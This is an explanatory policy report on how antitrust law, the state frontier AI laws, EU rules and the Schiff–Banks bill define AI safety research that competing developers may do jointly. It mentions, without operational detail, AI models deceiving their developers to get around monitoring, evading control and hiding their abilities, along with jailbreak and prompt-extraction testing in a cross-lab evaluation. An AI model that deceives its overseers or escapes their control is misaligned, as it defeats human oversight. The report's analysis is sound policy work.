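# How laws, industry bodies and grant programs define AI safety research that rival developers may do together

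## Antitrust law, rival AI developers and why the definition of safety research matters

AI safety research is, roughly, research meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies compete hard but share many safety problems, and a weakness that one finds in its own model may well exist in a rival's. Working together on such problems could save effort and catch mistakes that a single company would miss. In the United States, however, agreements between competitors are subject to antitrust law, which protects competition. How much rivals may do together can depend on what counts as safety research, and statutes, industry bodies and funders define it differently.

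### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court long ago limited it to unreasonable restraints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, gives the example that two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense, but may not do so unreasonably. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a company that decides alone to hold back a model does not violate it.

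Courts mostly use one of two tests. Under the first, per se illegality, some agreements are unlawful in themselves, including those between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. According to the FTC, once the plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the court decides the case without considering the agreement's actual effects or the business reasons for it.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. They consider the nature of the agreement, the harm it could cause and, in the FTC's summary, whether the companies reasonably needed it to achieve those benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says it is possible, perhaps likely, that most joint safety work would survive this test.

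The Sherman Act carries criminal fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and prison terms of up to ten years for individuals, though prosecutors usually seek these penalties only for clear and intentional violations such as price-fixing. Companies in a research partnership have more reason to worry about civil suits. Private parties who prove that a violation harmed them can collect three times their losses, and most states have antitrust laws of their own. Even a company that expects to win has to pay for years of litigation first.

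### Exemptions, safe harbors and guidance

Governments can reduce that risk in several ways, which differ mainly in whom they bind. An antitrust exemption is a statute under which specified conduct does not violate antitrust law. A safe harbor is a commitment by enforcers, or a rule in a statute, that specified conduct will not be penalized or will be treated more mildly. In agency guidance, enforcers explain how they read the law and intend to apply it.

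| Tool | Federal enforcers | Private plaintiffs | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption in a statute | Binding, within its terms | Binding | Binding on federal claims; on state-law claims only if the statute covers them |
| Safe harbor in a statute | Binding, as far as the promised treatment goes | Binding to the same extent | Same as for an exemption |
| Agency guidelines, including any safe harbor in them | A statement of intent, which the agencies can change | Not binding | Not binding |
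| Agency letter about one proposed project | A statement of intent about that project | Not binding | Not binding |

Cybersecurity is a precedent for moving from guidance to statute. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption for such sharing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* uses this history to argue that guidance on AI would help but would not be enough, because it would not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims. The article is advocacy, and its writers' institute advised the sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), called the Schiff–Banks bill here. Its point that guidance does not block these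 claims still holds, and Felstead makes it too.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) already gives joint research a limited safe harbor. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages, though companies can still lose a case under the Act.

Competitors have little general guidance on working together. The two agencies issued guidelines in 2000 with "safety zones", one of which covered collaborators who together held no more than 20% of a market. The rationale, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, is that firms with a small combined share generally lack the power to raise prices or shut out rivals for long. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. Felstead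 doubts that either threshold would help frontier developers, who are few and large. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. One of their reasons, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), was that the guidelines risked creating safe harbors with "no basis in federal antitrust statutes". The agencies were still working on a replacement in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the replacement should contain.

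Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, but an answer often takes months. Several experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) nonetheless preferred this route. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption for AI safety cooperation but saw value in guidance, and one member asked the agencies to reply promptly.

### What companies might do together

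Joint safety work takes several forms, and the legal risk varies a good deal among them.

The simplest form of cooperation is sharing findings, such as a new attack, a near miss or a method that worked. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models by harvesting the models' outputs. Even this sharing has gone slowly. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members were cautious about discussing how to identify such copying and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. Sharing technical findings is rarely an antitrust problem in itself. The risk grows when companies also share release dates, pricing plans or product strategy, because rivals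 can use that information to compete less.

Companies can also pool money for grants, as the Forum's members do through its AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research. They can build tools together, such as a shared set of tests or a model made only for trying out safety methods. They can also lend each other computing power for this work and test each other's models.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse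 than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In Anthropic's tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests for drug synthesis instructions. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, because each company knew its own models better and the tests were deliberately difficult. The important limit for antitrust purposes is that neither company tested the other's unreleased models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, but he has no direct evidence for this, and trade secrecy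 would explain it equally well.

Agreeing to delay a release is much riskier. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking steps such as giving models to selected partners first or slowing some releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If each company decides this alone, Section 1 does not apply. If they agree on it, a court could treat the agreement as competitors limiting output, which is ordinarily illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and their rivals would pause similar models. A contract to pause carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another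 company's product. Verification and penalties for backing out make a pause credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove the agreement.

A safety motive might not make such a deal lawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. However, no developer can count on a court agreeing.

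The political debate has also been mostly about slowing AI development. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is that established companies would use safety to protect their position. This applies less to joint research, though companies can use research as a cover for the same purpose.

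### Where safety work and product work overlap

Suppose two frontier developers want to work together on a training method that makes models follow instructions more safely. OpenAI's report describes an "instruction hierarchy", in which a model's built-in policies come first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. A model that follows this order is harder to trick into revealing a secret or dropping a safeguard. It is also a better product, because a bank that builds a customer-service assistant will pay more for a model that keeps to the bank's instructions whatever a customer types.

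One test in OpenAI's report shows how hard it can be to separate safety from product improvement. The instructions told o3 to guard a password and to reply "No way..." to wrong guesses. When a tester tried to make the model reveal its instructions, o3 gave a stock refusal. The password stayed secret, but the model had not given the reply the developer asked for. Training that corrected this would improve the product and add little safety, yet it might well be the same training that protects the password. Training models to reason before they answer raises the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI concluded from the exercise that such training helps both general capability and safety, although Claude Opus 4 did worse on some tests with reasoning switched on.

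Capability-enhancing work is research that makes a model better at tasks in general, whatever the researchers intended. People who want a special rule for safety research usually want it to exclude most of this work. They fear that rivals would otherwise merge their core research under a safety label or speed up the race between developers. Under ordinary antitrust law, by contrast, the rule of reason credits benefits to competition, and a better or cheaper product is the standard example. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts objected that agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh safety benefits against competitive harm, and doubted that the engineers' case allows such weighing. If the expert is right, two companies defending the instruction-following project in court would do well to stress how much it improves their products, even though that improvement is the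 feature most likely to disqualify the project under a narrow definition of safety research.

Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about what counts as safety testing. In August 2025, the same month the cross-evaluation came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, citing its terms of service. It had found that OpenAI engineers had used Claude's coding tool while testing GPT-5. According to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the access was for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

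### Three ways to define permitted work

A rule can define joint safety research in three main ways. The sample sentences below are simplified, and real texts often combine these methods, as the Schiff–Banks bill does.

A purpose-based definition permits collaboration based on the companies' aim: "Companies may work together for the purpose of preventing severe harm from AI systems." Under this definition, the instruction-following project qualifies if the companies can show that safety was their aim. If they also had a commercial aim, the result depends largely on whether the definition allows mixed aims.

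A topic-list definition names subjects or risks. It might, for example, allow companies to work together on resistance to jailbreaks, the detection of deception by models, and the prevention of biological misuse. A project qualifies if its subject is on the list, whatever the companies' motive. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, used a list of this general kind when it proposed favorable treatment for several types of collaboration, including standards and safety testing. A list is easier to check than a motive, but someone has to keep it up to date.

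An exclusion-based definition permits joint research in general and then lists exceptions, as in "Companies may do research together, except research that mainly improves the general capabilities of their models." The instruction-following project could be barred under this rule, or is at least open to dispute, because there is no agreed way to measure whether research "mainly" improves general capabilities. Exclusions aimed at conduct, such as fixing prices or allocating customers, are easier to apply because a company can avoid that conduct without deciding what its research is for.

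Some lawyers would not write a special definition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave frontier developers more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Very few definitions of AI safety research come from texts about antitrust. Laws on frontier AI define catastrophic risk to establish what developers must plan for and report. The Frontier Model Forum describes its subjects for its members and its grants, and government funders describe the projects they will pay for. If an antitrust rule borrowed this wording, omissions and broad terms would have different consequences. A researcher whose topic is missing from a grant call has to look for money elsewhere, but two companies whose project falls outside an antitrust exemption may have to defend it against a claim for triple damages. A broad definition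 of risk in a reporting law gives developers more to disclose, while in an exemption it would let them do more together.

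## How frontier AI laws define safety, catastrophic risk and safety protocols

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, and all three define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. New York and Illinois took their definitions from California's, and a draft bill in Congress follows it closely. Anyone who wants to tie joint safety research to an official list of dangers would probably start with California's definition. The European Union uses a broader concept, systemic risk.

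### The California definition

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have put duties on developers, auditors and operators of computing clusters, and would have required a way to shut a model down completely. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill covered mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and a loose category of grave harm to public safety and security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

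A year later he signed a narrower law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's building, storage, use or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

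The incident must also happen by one of three routes:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The phrase about human oversight means that SB 53 covers deliberate misuse by people mainly when it involves weapons of mass destruction. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the cyberattack provision does not seem to apply, because humans supervised the conduct. But help with a biological weapon is covered no matter how closely a human is involved.

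Three exceptions narrow the definition further. It excludes risk from information already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. It also excludes risk from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Elsewhere, the statute provides that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage.

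SB 53 separately defines critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state within 15 days. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count, so researchers can study deceptive models in such tests without having to report each instance.

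California's statute calls a safety protocol a frontier AI framework, defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write one, publish it and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The statute defines which risks are catastrophic, but each company sets its own danger thresholds and largely decides how to manage those risks. A company that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

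### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary from December, listed the trigger as "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replaced this wording on March 27, 2026, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's risk definition almost word for word, including the carve-outs, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

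The New York law is a little stricter in places. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten matters. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, and said that Congress and the president should pass something similar, according to Capitol News Illinois. The act uses the same risk definition and the same four kinds of incident, and requires frameworks to cover the same ten matters. The duty to have a framework starts on January 1, 2028, as does a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither of the other states requires such an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety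 Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as a common state model.

### Proposals in Congress and the EU's systemic risk

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft and the state laws define catastrophic risk in largely the same way. However, the draft does not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, which could make its definition considerably broader. For example, a long series of AI-run thefts that together cost more than $1 billion might qualify. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident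 is broader than the state laws' in that nobody has to have been hurt, but it leaves out models that deceive their developers.

The sponsors have since moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, licensed outside reviewers would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The state laws have no such standard, but they require a company to describe its mitigations and follow that description.

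Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. The heaviest duties apply from 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models.

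A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it specific measures for meeting the Act's broad duties. CSIS finds that the code covers the same dangers as the American laws and adds societal ones, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The code also requires outside evaluation of models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts.

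The table compares the three approaches. Its details on the federal draft come from the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, and most of its European details come from CSIS's.

| | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties start in January 2028 | Discussion draft; the frontier provisions are now in the FRONTIER Act | Act in force; signing the code is voluntary |
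| Models and companies covered | Models above 10^26 operations; framework duty only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Models above 10^26 operations; a frontier developer must have revenue above $50 million | Heaviest duties from 10^25 operations or by designation |
| Casualties and damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Largely the same, without the single-incident limit | No fixed figures |
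| Routes to harm | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | Largely the same | Similar dangers, plus large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights |
| Carve-outs from the risk definition | Information already public; lawful federal activity; no material contribution by the model | No notable difference from the states | None in the Act's definition |
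| What a safety protocol must contain | Standards and best practices; danger thresholds; mitigations; review before release or extensive internal use; use of third parties; updates; security of model weights; incident response; internal governance; risks from internal use | Thresholds and mitigations; security of model weights; internal governance; decisions on internal use and release | Risk assessment and mitigation, with security measures; the Act separately requires model evaluation and incident reporting |
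| Time to report an incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### Voluntary federal testing

The federal government also tests frontier models before release, with the companies' consent. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can share unreleased models for national security and cybersecurity assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to CSIS. Both arrangements focus on what a model can do and what that means for national security. Companies share their models with the government,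 not with each other, so the arrangements offer little to someone drafting a rule on what rivals may do together.

### What the laws provide on research and cooperation

None of the three state statutes defines safety research or has a provision on cooperation between frontier developers, though a few clauses relate to one or the other.

The most useful of these provisions is an exception for testing. All three states require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and giving a model to a third party normally counts as deployment. California and New York make an exception where the "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois adds researching it. The third party could be a competitor, so OpenAI could give Anthropic an unreleased model to test without first publishing a report on it. In their 2025 exchange, the two companies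 tested only released models. The exception removes one possible obstacle to testing unreleased ones, but it has no effect on antitrust claims.

The exception also does not distinguish safety work from product work. It would cover a rival that helped make the model more capable, because that rival would be "developing" the model. This is harmless in a law about when to publish a report, but the same wording in an antitrust exemption would let competitors build a model together.

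The New York State Senate's text exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models, but it does not define academic research. A company working with a university would still have all its own duties. The EU AI Act also has a research exemption.

Other clauses come closer to addressing cooperation. Each framework must describe how the company takes account of "industry-consensus best practices". An industry is unlikely to reach a consensus unless its members talk to each other, so the requirement implies some exchange between rivals. But the laws do not provide for that exchange, and a company could comply by reading what others publish. New York's new office may consider requirements for reporting or publishing "sharing plans and protocols". The phrase could mean plans for sharing information or the sharing of a company's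 plans, and the statute does not specify the recipients.

Rivals who train a frontier model together for safety experiments could take on extra duties. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", so the venture could itself count as a frontier developer and would then have to report incidents.

All three states also provide that their duties do not relieve anyone of obligations under other laws, which include antitrust law. A company therefore could not defend an agreement with a rival on the ground that it helped both companies write better frameworks.

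The proposals in Congress go somewhat further on research, but they do not address research by competitors. The June draft has a title on "Research, Development, and International Cooperation", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would set up government testbeds for AI systems and a voluntary program for testing foundation models. These proposals have little need to separate safety from other work. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include spending on training and fine-tuning as well as security and evaluation. Grouping these items is reasonable when adding up a company's spending, but an antitrust rule for safety research would have to separate them.

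### The case for borrowing the risk definitions

Congress could allow frontier developers to do joint research "to assess or mitigate catastrophic risk," as California defines the term. This would have advantages over inventing a new phrase.

Legislatures in three large states have already adopted the definition. Companies have to apply it whether or not they work together, so their lawyers and safety staff will have worked out what it covers before any joint project begins. Much of the evidence will be public, because large developers must publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. If two companies claimed that a project was about biological weapons, an enforcer could check whether either had ever treated them as a serious risk of its models.

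The definition is also narrow enough to exclude projects that make a chatbot more charming or cheaper to run, because no one could plausibly link such work to the deaths of more than 50 people.

Companies influenced these definitions. According to CSIS, the same few developers commented on every framework, the more demanding proposals failed, and the ones that became law mirrored existing industry practice. SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. This influence is a modest concern in a law that imposes duties, but a larger one in an exemption, because the companies that benefit would have helped set the limits of their own protection.

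According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft's bar on state laws would affect these three statutes most, so an exemption that referred to SB 53 by name might soon refer to a law that California could not enforce. Congress could avoid this by copying the law's wording instead, but it would have to decide whether to copy the computing threshold too. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and CSIS concluded that in practice the state laws would cover only those two companies. The true number of models is probably higher, since outsiders have to estimate these figures. An exemption would be hard to police if nobody outside the companies could tell which of them qualified.

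### Why a definition of harm does not define research

The more basic difficulty is that these definitions describe an outcome to prevent, and very different kinds of research can help prevent it. The instruction-following project, for example, would make a model harder to trick into explaining how to produce a nerve agent, so it mitigates a catastrophic risk as California defines it, but it would also improve the product. The 50-person threshold does not help a judge decide whether the companies may share the whole training method or only their test results on weapons questions.

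Companies could interpret the link between research and catastrophic risk very loosely. A model with better judgment makes fewer dangerous mistakes, and a model that is better at finding software flaws helps defenders fix them before an autonomous attack. Rivals could describe joint work on either as mitigation, and they might sincerely believe it. Congress could demand a closer link by permitting only research "directly" or "primarily" aimed at catastrophic risk, but then the limit would depend mostly on how that adverb was interpreted, and companies would again be arguing about the purpose of their research.

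The borrowed definition would also leave out much work that many people would call safety research. Its cyberattack route does not cover defending against hackers who use AI as a tool but stay in charge. Fraud spread over thousands of small thefts may not count as a single incident. The definition also omits large-scale manipulation, which the European code treats as a systemic risk. The Schiff–Banks bill lists its own risks rather than simply adopting the state definition.

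Experiments on small models may not fall under the state definition, which covers only risks from frontier models. Researchers often study deception in small models because the experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat. A court might accept that the findings were meant for larger systems, but the companies would not know until it ruled.

The words "foreseeable and material" could also cause trouble. Some of the most valuable safety research asks whether a danger exists at all, such as whether a model would ever hide its abilities from its developer. Nobody may be able to show that the risk is material until the research is done. A developer whose transparency report concluded that its model posed little risk of escaping control would also have to explain why joint research on escape still qualified. If it argued that the risk was serious, regulators could ask why it had reported little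 risk.

The phrase "potential for catastrophic risks", from SB 53's framework provisions, would suit an exemption better because it would cover research into dangers that nobody has yet confirmed. The stricter test could remain in the reporting laws. SB 53 already adjusts its definition of catastrophic risk in a similar way. In most of the law, the risk has to come from a frontier model, but in the whistleblower provisions it can come from any foundation model, so employees can raise concerns about risks that the company has no duty to report.

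A definition could also borrow the list of framework matters. Several of the ten describe activities: setting danger thresholds, applying mitigations, having third parties test them, securing model weights, and managing the risk that a model gets around oversight. These are much closer to research topics than a casualty figure is. But the list would need editing because it also includes reviewing risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, which each company has to do for itself. If competitors did this together, they would be jointly deciding when to release their products, which is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal.

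Another Illinois bill offers a model for using the protocols without borrowing any definition of research. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms are those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. An antitrust rule could similarly protect joint research only if every participant had described that kind of work in its published framework beforehand. Enforcers would know what to expect, and companies could not invent a safety purpose after being sued. But developers write their own frameworks, and SB 53 allows them to publish changes up to 30 days after making them. Unless someone else set a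 limit, a company could widen its antitrust protection by editing its own framework.

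## Defining permitted collaboration by its purpose

Antitrust courts usually give good intentions little weight. In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court said that a good intention does not save an otherwise objectionable restraint, though it can help a judge predict the restraint's effects. Under a purpose-based definition, good intentions count for much more. The leading example is the Schiff–Banks bill, which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026.

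### The case for a purpose test

Schnabel and Crane make the fullest case for the bill in their Just Security article. They had already drafted their own proposal in 2025.

Their argument is mainly about speed. They write that collaboration on security risks "needs to be possible on short timelines and in a flexible ...". If a researcher finds a way around one model's safeguards that probably works on rival models too, the natural step would be to call a counterpart at a rival company that day. At present, a company lawyer would first have to study the facts of that exchange, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask. Startups have even less time for legal review. The NCRPA, the joint-research law, suits partnerships with a formal contract, and agency review of a specific plan is too slow.

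If a statute protected exchanges made for a defined purpose, a developer's lawyer could approve a whole class of contacts with rivals in advance. A list of permitted projects would be less useful here because it couldn't include discoveries that haven't been made yet.

Schnabel and Crane's main example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Evidence of a distillation campaign is spread across many companies, so each sees only part of it. They could combine what they know about suspicious accounts, network origins and patterns of use. They might also need to act together. If one American developer limits a new model to trusted partners while a rival releases a comparable model to everyone, a Chinese lab can distill the rival's model. But an agreement to limit both releases could be illegal per se. Similarly, several companies might be willing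 to give the government more than the 30 days of early access that a recent executive order called for if their competitors did the same.

These examples mostly involve urgent threats and delayed releases. The argument from speed is weaker for a joint research project planned to last a year, which leaves time for a contract and a government filing. It is stronger for informal exchanges between researchers, such as asking a rival's team whether it has seen the same odd behavior or why an experiment failed.

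### The risks and activities that the bill covers

The bill does not define safety research. The word "research" does not appear in the U.S. Senate text at all, and "safety" appears only in a phrase about public health. The bill instead protects cooperation for a "covered artificial intelligence security purpose", which means protecting against, identifying, evaluating, testing, analyzing, preventing, investigating or mitigating a covered risk. A project therefore has to pass a purpose test and also concern a risk on a list. The listed risks are the potential for AI to:

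- be stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained, developed or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause operators to lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or public health;
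- substantially reduce the ability of developers, users, auditors or governments to oversee, evaluate, control or shut down the AI;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above;
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of those harms, or that benefits one of the four countries.

Much of what researchers call AI safety would have to qualify as work on the risk of reduced oversight. That risk expressly includes "deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity", so research on it should cover studies of models that deceive their developers or hide their abilities during tests. It should also cover work on reading a model's internal processes, if the aim is to monitor the model.

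The instruction-following project might qualify too, because a model that follows its developer's rules is easier to control. This breadth helps safety researchers, but it makes capability-enhancing work hard to exclude, because almost any training that makes a model follow instructions gives people more control over it. The word "substantially" rules out trivial cases, and a court would have to decide what else it rules out.

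The list avoids several problems with California's definition of catastrophic risk. It has no minimum number of deaths and no computing threshold, so companies could study small models. Because it covers the "potential" for harm, they could investigate a danger before anyone had shown it was real. It also covers criminals who direct an AI hacking tool themselves, at least where the tool amounts to an offensive cyber weapon. It leaves out ordinary fraud, discrimination and large-scale manipulation, unless companies can connect them to one of the six risks.

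The sponsors' summary is narrower than the bill. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes the purpose of permitted sharing as preventing, investigating or mitigating a risk. The bill also lists identifying, evaluating, testing and analyzing, which most clearly describe research. Without those words, two companies that only wanted to measure how often their models give deceptive answers would have a weaker claim to protection.

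Companies could exchange "information or assistance", and assistance includes "software, hardware, data, personnel, and other resources". Developers could therefore do much more than warn each other about attacks. They could lend each other chips, training data or engineers, which would be enough to run a joint laboratory.

The press release also says the bill covers coordination through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body. The bill names neither, so companies working through them would have to meet the same conditions as everyone else. A Google executive quoted in the release welcomed the chance to collaborate on "standards and benchmarks". The bill would clearly cover a shared test of whether models can help make a nerve agent, but probably not one of how well models write software, unless the companies could tie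 it to a listed risk such as autonomous improvement.

### Exclusive purpose and the other conditions

The bill requires the cooperation to have a covered security purpose as its "exclusive purpose", but an action still qualifies if no more than "an insubstantial part of the relevant action" is for other purposes.

The bill does not define the "relevant action". If the action is a whole year's project, a week of product work might be insubstantial. If every meeting or transfer of data is a separate action, that same week could fall entirely outside the exemption. An action is also hard to divide when the same work serves two purposes. In the instruction-following project, the hours cannot be split between safety and the product, because the same training improves both.

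Earlier versions based protection on different things. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, based it on how companies used the information or assistance. A company that used a jointly developed training method mostly to improve its products would have lost protection, even if it had begun the project for security reasons. A July 13 version by Schiff and Banks, in the Congressional Record, based protection on the information or assistance itself. The bill bases it on the action, which puts more weight on why the companies worked together than on what they did with the results.

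Under a separate condition, a company that receives information or assistance keeps its protection only if it uses what it receives for a covered security purpose and has "reasonable internal controls to limit the extent" of other uses. The controls do not have to prevent other uses completely, so the text could allow a developer to also put the instruction-following method into its commercial model, provided that it used the method for security and kept some limits in place. A court might read the condition more strictly. In either case, a recipient that misused the information would lose its protection, while a company that supplied it in good faith could keep its own.

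The bill makes the exemption an affirmative defense, so a company that relies on it has the burden of showing that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose.

The bill also lists conduct that its sharing provision does not permit: price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts, and exchanges of price or cost information. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) claims that the bill also prohibits "any other anticompetitive conduct" unrelated to security. The bill's text has no such general ban, although the exclusive-purpose test would often produce the same result.

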